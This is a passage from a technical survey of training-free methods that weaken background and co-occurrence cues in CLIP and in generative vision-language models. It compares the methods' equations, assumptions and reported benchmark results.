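ComCLIP and GCLIP add object regions to the image embedding, but the background stays in it. Other methods weaken the background itself. Most of them target $\Delta_{\text{rest}}$, the masked-object test's measure of how much the rest of the image favours one class over another. A method can subtract this difference from the score, or reduce the difference to zero by changing the background's pixels or the class descriptions. It can also discard the background entirely. Each option needs a way to tell the object from the background, and some methods also need a list of likely backgrounds or a set of labelled images.

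### Dividing the embedding among patches

CounterfactualCLIP, the method of Peng and colleagues, works without a detector. It estimates what each patch contributes to the image embedding. In CLIP's most common image encoder, a special vector called the class token gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and its final state becomes the embedding. In each layer, several *attention heads* add a weighted sum of patch features to it. The contribution of patch $j$ is everything it supplies over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

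$$v_j=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_j^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,p_j^{\,l-1}+\frac{\varepsilon}{N}$$

Here $a_j^{l,h}$ is the class token's attention to the patch, $p_j^{\,l-1}$ is the patch's feature from the previous layer, and $W^{l,h}$ converts that feature into a vector in the embedding space. The term $\varepsilon$ covers all other contributions to the embedding. The method treats it as the same for all images and divides it equally among the $N$ patches.

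To justify this, Peng and colleagues replaced parts of the encoder's output with their average over a batch of images. ViT-B/32's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.6% to 0.2% when they replaced the attention terms, and only to 64.3% when they replaced all the other terms. But because patches exchange information inside the encoder, the contribution of a patch on the bird may also reflect the water around it.

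The method then compares each contribution with each class description. A sigmoid, $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which is the patch's object weight for that class. The background weight is high when no class fits:

$$w_c(j)=\sigma(v_j\cdot t_c),\qquad w_{\text{bg}}(j)=1-\max_c\,\sigma(v_j\cdot t_c)$$

The method averages the contributions with these weights to get an object embedding $o_c$ for each class and one background embedding $b$, which it scales to length one. The weights come from the same class scores that the method is meant to correct. If CLIP associates ponds with "waterbird", the method may count patches of pond as part of the bird.

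The scale of the scores also affects which patches the method selects. The pseudocode replaces the graded weights with a cut-off, which Peng and colleagues usually set at about 0.3. For plain cosine similarities, both $\sigma(s)$ and $1-\sigma(s)$ are above 0.3 whenever $s$ is between −0.85 and 0.85. Nearly every patch would then count as both object and background, and the two embeddings would be almost identical. If the scores are multiplied by 100, as in CLIP's softmax, a similarity of just 0.01 excludes a patch from the background. The published equations omit this factor, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the code and look at which patches it selects.

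### Subtracting the background's score

The first correction subtracts the background's score for each class from that of the whole image:

$$S_{\text{sub}}(c)=v\cdot t_c-\gamma\,b\cdot t_c$$

Peng and colleagues normally set the strength $\gamma$ to 1. The following invented scores are for a landbird over water:

| | "Landbird" | "Waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Background | 0.17 | 0.22 |
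| After subtraction, $\gamma=1$ | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The subtraction changes the margin for "landbird" from −0.02 to +0.03, which corrects the label. Any $\gamma$ above 0.4 would do so.

Now suppose a waterbird is on the same water and the whole image scores 0.21 for "landbird" and 0.25 for "waterbird". CLIP labels this image correctly, but subtracting the full background score leaves 0.04 and 0.03, which changes the label to "landbird". Only a $\gamma$ between 0.4 and 0.8 labels both birds correctly. Without labelled images, a user cannot tell where this range lies, or whether it exists.

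### Placing the object in other scenes

The second correction mixes the object embedding with the embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_M$ of other scenes. It scores each mixture, subtracts the score of the added scene, and averages the results:

$$S_{\text{mix}}(c)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[\big(\alpha\,o_c+(1-\alpha)\,z_m\big)\cdot t_c-\gamma\,z_m\cdot t_c\Big]$$

The final score is $(1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{sub}}(c)+\lambda\,S_{\text{mix}}(c)$. When there are many classes, only the five that CLIP ranks highest get the second correction.

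The method has three variants, which differ in where the scenes come from:

- **External:** 800 photographs from Places, a database of scenes. Peng and colleagues chose 16 kinds of scene by hand for each test dataset.
- **Internal:** the background embeddings of other images in the same test batch.
- **Virtual:** 400 scene descriptions that a language model wrote, embedded with CLIP's text encoder.

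The external and virtual variants require knowing what kinds of places occur in the data. The external variant has an added advantage on Waterbirds, whose backgrounds also come from Places. The internal variant needs no list of scenes, but it needs a varied batch, so it cannot process a single image by itself.

To continue the example, suppose the object embedding scores 0.24 for "landbird" and 0.21 for "waterbird", and the added scenes score 0.18 and 0.19 on average. With $\alpha=0.6$, the mixtures score 0.216 and 0.202. Subtracting the scene scores leaves 0.036 and 0.012. With $\lambda=0.7$, the final scores are 0.040 for "landbird" and 0.014 for "waterbird".

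This calculation skips one step, since the method also scales each mixture to length one. Without that step, and with $\gamma=1$, the formula becomes much simpler:

$$S_{\text{mix}}(c)=\alpha\,(o_c\cdot t_c-\bar z\cdot t_c)$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of the scene embeddings. The correction therefore mainly compares how well the object fits a class with how well an average scene fits it. If most of the added scenes were lakes, the method would penalise "waterbird" for every image. The choice of scenes affects the balance between the classes as well as the influence of the background.

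Peng and colleagues justify this step with back-door adjustment, as Jiang and colleagues did for ComCLIP. The argument fits better here because the method averages over scenes with equal weights. Still, mixing two embeddings only approximates encoding a picture of the object in a new place.

### How well the counterfactual method works

On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy rises from 34.6% to between 65.7% and 79.2%, depending on the variant:

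| Variant | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 88.5% | 34.6% | 59.0% | 94.4% | 64.9% |
| External | 79.2% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Internal | 87.3% | 79.0% | 71.8% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Virtual | 90.6% | 82.9% | 65.7% | 79.9% | 83.7% |

With the external variant, the background makes almost no difference to accuracy for either kind of bird. But accuracy for waterbirds on water falls by 11 to 15 points in the three variants, as in the example where subtraction removed helpful evidence. With ViT-L/14, this familiar combination has the lowest accuracy of any group in two of the variants, at 82.1% and 80.8%.

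Worst-group accuracy can also understate an improvement. With ViT-H/14, the virtual variant raises it only from 41.3% to 68.4%. But the variant's accuracy for waterbirds is nearly the same on land (68.4%) and on water (70.4%), whereas plain CLIP had a gap of 28 points. The remaining errors come mostly from the model's tendency to answer "landbird", which weakening the background does not fix.

The results on UrbanCars are weaker. With ViT-B/16, accuracy on cars with a conflicting background rises from 37.2% to between 45.6% and 48.0%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. With ViT-L/14, it rises only from 32.8% to at most 36.0%. Each figure comes from 250 images, so its standard error is about three points. The published average also leaves out the hardest cars, whose background and extra object both conflict with the class.

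Gains are also smaller on NICO, a set of over 25,000 real photographs of 19 kinds of animal and vehicle in different settings. The virtual variant raises accuracy in the worst setting, averaged over the 19 classes, from 88.5% to 89.4% with ViT-B/32 and from 89.9% to 92.8% with ViT-B/16. Plain CLIP already does well on this set, so the method has less to correct.

Peng and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time: the subtraction, the mixing with other scenes, and the filter that selects scenes unlike the original. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, average accuracy stayed above 75% whichever part they removed, compared with 64.9% for plain CLIP. Replacing the scenes with random vectors gave only 65.2% with ViT-B/32 and lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 59.9% with ViT-B/16, so the content of the scenes matters. They reported only average accuracy for these tests, which therefore don't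 show which part helps the worst group.

A new user should probably expect worse results than Peng and colleagues report, because of how they chose the settings. They recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 and a $\lambda$ of 0.6 to 0.8, and they studied the effect of $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and the number of scenes on Waterbirds itself. For the virtual variant on this dataset, they used 270 scenes with the two smaller models, 190 with ViT-L/14 and 90 with ViT-H/14. They name no separate validation set, and they write in the paper's checklist that they "select the best round as the result". A fairer test would fix all the settings on one dataset and apply them unchanged to another.

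With 100 scenes whose embeddings are already available, the method adds less than 0.1% to CLIP's computation. But it needs the attention weights and patch features from every layer, so it does not work with a service that returns only the final embedding.

### Making the background neutral

SegDebias, by Wu and Cai, changes the picture instead of the score. The user names the part of the image that matters, such as "bird" or "hair". The method masks out this part with a detector and a segmentation model, as in the masked-object test. It then takes the rest of the image, $x_{\text{rest}}$, and looks for a change $\delta$ to the remaining pixels that makes all class scores equal:

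$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos\big(f(x_{\text{rest}}+\delta),t_i\big)-\cos\big(f(x_{\text{rest}}+\delta),t_j\big)\Big]^2$$

The optimisation stops when no two class scores differ by more than 0.001, which takes less than 70 milliseconds on average on a data-centre GPU. The method then puts the original bird back and classifies the result. (The published equation adds $\delta$ to the embedding, but the method has to change pixels, or it could not restore the bird afterwards.)

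SegDebias requires specifying what the object is, but not which background misleads the model. It also requires the list of classes, because a background that is neutral between two classes may favour a third. It makes the background neutral only while the bird is missing. Once the bird is back, its patches and those of the background affect each other inside the encoder, so the background may again favour a class.

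With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rises from 45.3% to 71.6%, and average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.2%. On CelebA, the worst group improves from 72.8% to 81.6%, while the average falls from 87.6% to 85.1%. Wu and Cai also tested simpler versions on Waterbirds:

| Input | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Bird alone | 56.5% | 88.9% |
| Background filled with noise | 33.9% | 60.2% |
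| Bird placed on a random noisy background | 64.3% | 86.2% |
| Full SegDebias | 71.6% | 88.2% |

Placing the bird on a random noisy background gives 72% of the full method's gain without any optimisation. The paper describes the two noise versions in similar terms, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 30 points. The result depends heavily on what replaces the background, so it makes sense to try several fills.

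The full method is also 15 points more accurate in the worst group than using the bird alone, but its average accuracy is slightly lower. It must therefore lose accuracy in other groups, possibly because the optimised background shifts the balance between the two labels. Accuracy for all four groups would help to test this.

Smaller models lose more average accuracy. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy rises from 41.5% to 50.2%, but average accuracy falls from 69.1% to 61.1%. With ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rises from 25.8% to 36.4% and average accuracy falls from 79.8% to 74.8%. Wu and Cai emphasise the smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy. For ViT-B/32, the gap shrinks by 16.7 points, but the 8-point drop in average accuracy accounts for almost half of that.

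### Finding the object with CLIP alone

Lu, Pan and Wang (2025), in *Think Twice*, remove the background without a detector or segmentation model. Their method uses CLIP's own patch features:

1. It encodes the image and stores its patch features in a queue with those of other test images.
2. It uses principal component analysis to reduce each patch feature to three numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible.
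3. It sorts the image's patches into three clusters with similar features.
4. It compares each cluster with a general description, such as "a photo of a bird", and keeps the best match.
5. It classifies the chosen cluster as "landbird" or "waterbird".

The user has to supply only the general description and the class names. However, the queue length differs between datasets, from 12 images for CelebA to 50 for UrbanCars, and an image's clusters can depend on which other images are in the queue.

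To measure the quality of the masks, Lu, Pan and Wang use the *Dice score*. For a predicted region $A$ and a reference region $B$, it is

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If the chosen cluster has 60 patches, the reference mask has 40, and they share 35, the score is 0.7. The cluster covers most of the bird but also includes 25 background patches. The reference masks come from Grounding DINO and a segmentation model, so a high score shows agreement with those models, not necessarily with the bird's true outline.

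The quality of the masks matters most on UrbanCars. *Think Twice* reports that worst-group accuracy there rose from 6.8% to 58.8% with ViT-H/14, but only from 16.8% to 22.8% with ViT-B/32, whose masks often failed to separate the car from objects such as stop signs. ViT-H/14 uses 256 patches instead of 49, so its masks can be finer. On Waterbirds, the two models improved by similar amounts, from 43.7% to 61.8% with ViT-B/32 and from 49.7% to 62.5% with ViT-H/14. Average accuracy rose in all four cases.

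About three-quarters of the added running time comes from filling the queue, which requires another pass through the image encoder. Reducing and clustering the features takes most of the rest. Reusing the patch features from CLIP's ordinary pass could therefore speed up the method.

### Tuning the class descriptions for each image

The same condition, $\Delta_{\text{rest}}=0$, can also be met by changing the text. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Feature Eraser*, replace the words "a photo of a" with adjustable vectors and tune them separately for each test image. The tuning uses auxiliary images, which show what the model should ignore. It lowers the following loss, where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for an auxiliary image and $K$ is the number of classes:

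$$\mathcal L=\sum_{c=1}^{K}p_c\log(K\,p_c)$$

The loss is zero when all classes are equally likely. With two classes and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.37. The method then classifies the original image with the tuned descriptions. It runs at test time and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, but it does not reweight image regions and needs several rounds of optimisation for every image.

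The auxiliary images can be the segmented background, small patches from the corners of the test image, or similar pictures from an unrelated dataset. Corner patches require no knowledge of the background, but they work only if a corner does not show enough of the object to identify it.

Tuning can also minimize this loss by making the descriptions of both classes identical, but this is useless because the model then scores both classes equally for every bird as well as every background. On Waterbirds, Ma and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards confident predictions for the part of the image they want to keep. This term prevents identical descriptions but doesn't ensure that the predictions are correct.

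Gupta, Das and Sethi (2026), in *BiPrompt*, extend the method. They separate object and background with Grad-CAM, a technique that estimates which parts of an image influence a prediction most. They also move each class description towards the average $\bar t$ of all the descriptions:

$$\hat t_c=\alpha\,t_c+(1-\alpha)\,\bar t$$

For any positive $\alpha$, this formula can change the ranking of the classes only if the new vectors are rescaled to length one, because the term $(1-\alpha)\,v\cdot\bar t$ is the same for every class.

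The published loss for the background also appears to have the wrong sign. It subtracts the similarity between the predictions for the background and for the whole image, so minimising it makes them more alike. Reversing the sign would push the predictions too far apart. If the model is sure that the image shows a waterbird, the loss would be lowest when the model is sure that the background shows a landbird, rather than when its prediction is split evenly between the two.

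The table compares both methods with simply masking the background. CamelDeer and SpiderCrab are test sets that Ma and colleagues made with image generators, and they show animals in untypical places, such as deer in a desert. All figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Test and model | Plain model | Background masked | Spurious Feature Eraser | BiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 40.0% | 51.5% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
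| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 32.9% | 40.8% | 58.9% | 60.1% |
| Waterbirds, BLIP2 | 28.2% | 35.1% | 34.7% | 35.5% |
| CamelDeer, ViT-B/32 | 66.4% | 87.2% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| SpiderCrab, ViT-B/32 | 42.0% | 90.4% | 94.7% | 95.4% |

Masking alone provides most of the gain on the generated images and all of it with BLIP2, so it makes sense to try it before tuning anything. BiPrompt improves on its predecessor by about one point. Gupta and colleagues used a segmentation model to find the backgrounds in these tests, so the results do not show whether Grad-CAM can find them well enough.

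### Shifting the whole embedding

Two other methods do not locate the background at all. Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, introduce TIE, which subtracts a background direction from the image embedding:

$$v'=v-\lambda_a u_a$$

Here $u_a$ is the text embedding of a background description, such as "a photo with a water background". The number $\lambda_a$ is the average inner product between $u_a$ and the embeddings of images with that background. The subtraction changes the margin between two classes by

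$$-\lambda_a\,u_a\cdot(t_1-t_2)$$

This is the same for every image with background $a$. TIE therefore acts like a separate decision threshold for each background. It cannot take into account that one picture shows a large lake and another only a puddle.

TIE needs a background label for every test image. A variant, TIE*, uses CLIP to infer the label, which lowers the gain. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rises from 31.9% to 78.8% with true labels but only to 61.6% with inferred ones. With ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder, TIE* falls slightly below plain CLIP. In a test with ViT-B/32, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,000 images with background labels, and its predictions worked nearly as well as the true labels.

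DAT, the reference-image method of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, works with groups, each a combination of class and background. It divides the similarity $s$ between the image and the description of a group by a measure $D$ of how isolated the image is among that group's reference images:

$$\tilde s=\frac{s}{(D+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On Waterbirds, $\lambda$ is 10, so a $D$ of 1.1 divides the similarity by 2.6. Similarities of 0.24 and 0.22 differ by a factor of only 1.09, which a 1% difference in $D$ can outweigh. The reference images can therefore easily matter more than the text.

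With ViT-L/14, DAT reaches a worst-group accuracy of 83.3% using 56 reference images for each of the four groups, all from the Waterbirds training set. The variant DAT* infers the backgrounds of the reference images but still uses their class labels, and it reaches 79.8%. A fair comparison would be with a simple classifier trained on the same 224 images.

The table shows what a user has to provide for the main methods, in addition to the class names:

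| Method | Information | Other models or access |
|---|---|---|
| CounterfactualCLIP | Typical scenes, or a varied batch of test images | CLIP's internal features |
| SegDebias | Name of the object | Detector, segmentation model, optimisation for each image |
| *Think Twice* | General description of the object, other test images | CLIP's patch features |
| Spurious Feature Eraser | Examples of what to ignore | Usually a segmentation model, optimisation for each image |
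| TIE | Background descriptions, a background label for each test image | None |
| DAT | Group descriptions, labelled reference images | None |

TIE and DAT can correct only for backgrounds that the user lists. If a cow next to the car misleads the model but the list includes only city and country backgrounds, the cow's influence remains. SegDebias and *Think Twice* can remove such an object without anyone naming it, if the mask excludes it.

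### Why gains from different papers are not comparable

The published gains start from very different baselines. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of unmodified CLIP on Waterbirds:

| Source | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 34.6% | 52.5% | 41.3% |
| Wu and Cai | 41.5% | 45.3% | – |
| Ma and colleagues | 40.0% | 32.9% | – |
| Lu and colleagues (TIE) | 41.4% | 31.9% | – |
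| *Think Twice* | 43.7% | – | 49.7% |

For ViT-L/14, the baselines differ by more than 20 points, which is most of the 26-point gain that SegDebias reports. The encoders have the same name but were used with different weights and prompts. Peng and colleagues used weights trained on LAION-2B, with 80 sentence templates for each class, while Wu and Cai used OpenAI's weights, with one sentence. The images may also differ, because researchers can create their own versions of Waterbirds.

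A larger gain may reflect only a lower starting point. With ViT-L/14, TIE gains 47 points and reaches 78.8%. The internal variant of CounterfactualCLIP gains 33 points and reaches 85.7%. Neither the gains nor the final accuracies show which method would do better with the same weights, prompts and images.

Results for competing methods also vary between papers. PerceptionCLIP, which infers the background and adds it to the class description, has a worst-group accuracy of 54.1% with ViT-L/14 in the TIE paper and 70.7% in Peng and colleagues' paper. Copying can introduce further errors. For ROBOSHOT with ResNet-50, the TIE paper gives 26.6%, but the comparison table in the DAT paper gives 69.6%. The DAT table also lists a gap of 42.45 points between worst-group and average accuracy, which matches only the TIE paper's figures.

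## Reweighting image regions in models that generate text

Many newer models answer questions about an image in words. A vision encoder turns the image into patch features, and a small connecting network converts these into vectors that a language model can process. The language model takes these vectors and the question as input and generates the answer one token at a time. These models have no single image embedding to correct, so region reweighting has to change how much each patch influences the answer while the model is generating it.

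The language model gets information from the patches through attention. For each new word piece, every attention head gives each patch and each earlier word piece a score $S_i$. A softmax turns the scores into weights $A_i$, which the head uses to add up the value vectors $V_i$:

$$A_i=\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i A_i V_i$$

A method can change either the scores or the values. Both options leave the trained weights unchanged but require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on models available only through an online service.

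### Relation-aware Visual Enhancement

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement*, try to correct false statements about actions, for example that a man is riding a surfboard when he is only holding it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, they found that patches make up 87.8% of the input. Beyond the first two layers, however, the patches get only 4.2% to 16.4% of the attention. Relation-aware Visual Enhancement (RVE) raises the attention to patches that seem to matter for the action:

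1. GPT-5 takes a question such as "Does a man hold a surfboard?" and replaces the verb with one that involves a different body part, such as "ride". People check the result.
2. The model processes both questions with the same image, and RVE measures how much each head's attention to the patches changes.
3. In each selected middle layer, RVE picks the five heads that change most and the five that change least.
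4. It averages the attention scores of the five sensitive heads and marks the highest-scoring patches (5% of them for LLaVA). It does the same for the five insensitive heads.
5. It drops every patch that both groups marked, because the insensitive heads mostly pick out background.
6. It raises the scores of the remaining patches in all heads of the layer.

The measure in step 2 compares a head's attention to the patches for the original verb, $A$, with its attention for the new verb, $\hat A$:

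$$\text{ARS}=\frac{\lVert A-\hat A\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert A\rVert+\lVert \hat A\rVert\right)}$$

Suppose a head gives 8% of its attention to the hands and 2% to the feet for "hold", and the reverse for "ride". Its ARS is about 1.03, while a head whose attention doesn't change with the verb has an ARS of 0. The highest values occur in the middle layers. Switching off the sensitive heads lowered accuracy sharply, but switching off random heads lowered it only slowly.

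This is good evidence that the heads matter for questions about actions. But the two questions always name the same participants in the same order, so a head can get a high ARS by attending to hands for "hold" and feet for "kick", without distinguishing whose hands or feet they are.

Step 6 uses the rule $\tilde S_i=S_i+\beta\,|S_i|$ with $\beta=1$, so a positive score doubles and a negative one becomes zero. This multiplies the patch's weight by $e^{|S_i|}$ before the softmax normalizes the weights. The factor is 7.4 for a score of 2 or −2 and 1.6 for a score of 0.5. Adding the same constant to all of a head's scores would leave its ordinary attention unchanged but would change these factors. The strength of the boost therefore depends partly on an offset unrelated to the patch's relevance.

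### Where the gains come from

Qin and colleagues tested RVE on five models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The main benchmarks, MMRel and R-Bench, ask yes-or-no questions about relations. Some R-Bench questions concern the whole image, and others concern two objects marked with coloured boxes or masks. The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B without and with RVE:

| Test | Actions | Actions, RVE | Spatial relations | Spatial relations, RVE |
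|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRel, photographs | 71.1% | 78.1% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| MMRel, generated images | 69.1% | 71.6% | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| R-Bench, whole image | 78.1% | 79.1% | 78.2% | 79.1% |
| R-Bench, marked objects | 62.9% | 74.5% | 60.9% | 75.2% |

RVE selects its heads by changing action verbs, so its gains on spatial relations show how well that selection transfers. The transfer is weak on MMRel, where all four models tested still score between 54% and 57% with RVE, compared with 50% for guessing.

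The large gains on marked objects have a simpler explanation than better recognition of relations. For the action questions, the paper also reports the F1 score, a measure that combines missed and false "yes" answers. If $a$ is the accuracy, $F$ the F1 score and "yes" the positive class, as is usual in such tests, the shares of all questions that the model answers correctly with "yes" and with "no" are

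$$\text{correct yes}=\frac{F\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F)},\qquad \text{correct no}=a-\text{correct yes}$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on actions, this gives:

| Test | Correct "yes" | Correct "yes", RVE | Correct "no" | Correct "no", RVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRel, photographs | 49.2% | 47.0% | 21.9% | 31.1% |
| R-Bench, whole image | 63.9% | 62.3% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| R-Bench, marked objects | 51.3% | 72.2% | 11.7% | 2.3% |

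On the MMRel photographs, the model rejects more false statements, as intended. On marked objects, it answers "yes" far more often and almost stops giving correct "no" answers. The same calculation for ShareGPT4V-7B, another of the five models, shows that "yes" is the right answer to at least 74.1% of these questions, so always answering "yes" would do about as well as LLaVA-1.5-7B with RVE, which scores 74.5%.

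The rise from 60.9% to 75.2% on spatial relations may have the same cause, but Qin and colleagues report no F1 scores for that test. Their table also contains at least one error. It lists an F1 score of 83.15% for the unmodified LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which is impossible at an accuracy of 64.59%.

The gains on MMRel are more convincing. On the photographs, raising attention without step 5 brought LLaVA-1.5-7B to 74.9%, and dropping the background patches added 3.2 points. No ablation raised attention to random patches, so it is unclear how much the choice of patches contributes. When the models had to describe the relation in a sentence, RVE raised GPT-5-mini's rating of their answers by only 0.06 to 0.19 points out of 10.

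### Following attention from word to word

More attention to the image does not necessarily help with relations. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised LLaVA-1.5's attention to all image patches by increasing amounts. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, the F1 score rose steadily, by 3.1 points in total. On Reefknot, a relation benchmark, the score rose slightly with mild amplification and fell back to about where it started with stronger amplification.

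They then compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect descriptions of relations. In the incorrect ones, attention tended to stay on the same patches from word to word. To test whether this is harmful, they mixed the attention from the previous step into the current one. With equal parts, the Reefknot score fell from 64.4 to 47.7. In a control that spread attention out by the same amount but used only the current step, the score fell to 55.9. About half of the loss therefore comes from spreading attention out, and the rest from carrying over the old focus.

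Their method, Inertia-aware Visual Excitation (IVE), changes the value vectors. For each patch, it compares the current attention $a$ with a running average $\tilde a$ of earlier attention:

$$r=\frac{a-\tilde a}{\sqrt{\tilde a\,(1-\tilde a)}}$$

If $r$ exceeds a threshold of about 3, IVE multiplies the patch's values by 1.1. If the patch gets above-average attention without such a rise, IVE reduces its values by up to 10%, depending on how often this has happened before.

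With the settings for LLaVA-1.5, the latest step makes up 91% of the running average, so the average mostly reflects one word piece. The threshold is also high, since a patch that averages 0.1% of the attention would have to jump to 9.6% to be selected. Taken literally, the formula mainly boosts patches that had almost no attention before, so anyone applying IVE should count how many patches it selects.

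Gong and colleagues tested IVE on 7-billion-parameter models, of which Qwen2.5-VL is the newest. They also reimplemented RVE from its description:

| Model | Test | Unmodified | RVE | IVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Reefknot, yes/no | 64.4 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| InstructBLIP | Reefknot, yes/no | 56.3 | 56.8 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Reefknot, yes/no | 72.1 | 72.4 | 74.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Hal-Eval, relations | 52.7 | 55.4 | 57.7 |
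| InstructBLIP | Hal-Eval, relations | 49.8 | 52.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hal-Eval, relations | 62.4 | 65.7 | 67.8 |

RVE's gains are much smaller here than on MMRel, although a competitor's reimplementation may understate them. IVE's gains on Reefknot fall from almost 3 points to between 1.3 and 1.7 when all three models use the same settings. The benefit is not specific to relations, since IVE also raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 83.3% to 90.5%.

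Other training-free methods combine reweighting with step-by-step reasoning. *ChainMPQ* (2025) strengthens the image patches that match the subject and the object, then splits the question about their relation into simpler ones and uses the earlier answers to help answer the later ones. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) amplifies the model's attention during reasoning to the regions that a question refers to, but does not specifically target relations.

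### How newer models do on relation tests

Most models in these experiments perform far worse than newer ones. To score a generative model on Winoground, one can ask it whether an image shows a caption and use the probability of "yes". *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports group scores of 27.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, compared with 9.0% for CLIP and 85.5% for people.

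Bhattacharya then used a parser to extract the relations from each caption. Prompting Qwen3-VL to identify which of these relations were visible before judging the match raised its score to 66.0%, a gain of 13 items out of 400. Adding the extracted relations to LLaVA's prompt lowered its score to 20.3%.

GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, reaches 69.75% by the usual group score. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that this score understates what models can do, and propose a single condition for each item:

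$$s(C_0,I_0)+s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1)+s(C_1,I_0)$$

If a model favours one image or one caption regardless of its partner, that preference adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancels out. With this rule, GPT-4.1 scores 91.4%, and SigLIP-B16, a small two-encoder model, rises from 10.25% to 67%. But the chance score also rises, from 16.7% to 50%, and the rule assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. The 91.4% is therefore not comparable with the human score, and it doesn't apply to someone checking a single caption against a single image.

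A strong generative model may also lose some of this ability when developers tune it to produce embeddings. *MLLMCLIP* (2026) found that recent open models do consistently well on SugarCrepe when they answer questions, while versions tuned for embeddings score much lower. The captions alone may account for part of the high scores.

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) is a test with fewer such shortcuts. Each of its 192 generated images shows a person in red and a person in blue, one acting on the other. The model has to decide whether a sentence correctly states who acts on whom. The sentences are in six languages, and either person may be named first. Qwen3-VL-32B is nearly perfect, and InternVL3.5-38B scores at least 90% in every language when the person acted on is named first. Current open models can therefore solve role swaps, at least in simple scenes.

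Smaller models are less reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B identifies who is acting in 99.0% of the images and understands certain Turkish and Japanese sentences perfectly, but its accuracy in comparing those sentences with images is only 65.1% and 63.3%, where chance is 50%. Prompts that warned about word order or asked for the roles first did not reliably help any of the models tested. Since Qwen3-VL-8B already recognises the roles in the image, stronger attention to the right region would probably not fix its comparison errors.

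Correct answers can also come with faulty reasoning. On the spatial questions of *SpatialChain* (2026), a judge model classified the written reasoning as not properly supporting the answer in 24.6% of GPT-5.4's correct answers and 39.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. With a second judge model, the shares were 37.3% and 54.6%, so the ranking of the two models is more reliable than the exact figures.

### Whether co-occurrence errors persist

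Models can improve on relation tests and still rely on things that usually occur together. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measures this reliance with ordinary photographs. GPT-4 lists cues that often accompany an object, such as a street for a fire hydrant. A detector sorts the photographs by whether they contain each cue, and the model being tested is asked whether the object is present.

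The newest model tested is Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026. On COCO photographs, it recognised objects 96.9% of the time with the usual cue and 86.4% without it. When the object was absent, the model reported seeing it in 6.8% of images with the cue and 0.3% of images without the cue. For GPT-4o-mini, an older model, recognition fell from 88.0% with the cue to 67.6% without it. These averages use the cue with the largest effect for each object, so a typical cue has a smaller effect.

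The most important finding for region reweighting is from Hosseini and colleagues, who showed that simple classifiers trained on the vision encoder's features, without the language model, depend on cues about as much as the full Qwen2-VL does. When they removed the object's patches before encoding, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. RVE and IVE act only after the encoder, when the remaining patch features may already carry the misleading association.

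*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 124 such errors from existing benchmarks. In one example, the model describes a person with ski poles as skiing, although the person is walking. All 15 models tested, released between 2023 and 2025, did worse than guessing (40.7%) on the original images. But the researchers selected these images from GPT-4o's errors, so the results exaggerate how often such mistakes occur.

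Newly generated images with the same misleading cues are a fairer test. OpenAI's o3, which the researchers did not use to select the errors, correctly answered 50.0% of the questions about these images, compared with 85.5% of ordinary questions. Neither SpurLens nor SpuriVerse covers the strongest models of late 2026.

Prompting GPT-4o to look for misleading features and ignore them raised its accuracy on the generated SpuriVerse images from 42.9% to 58.1%. But in SpurLens, most of the gap remained for three small open models even when the prompt named the misleading cue.

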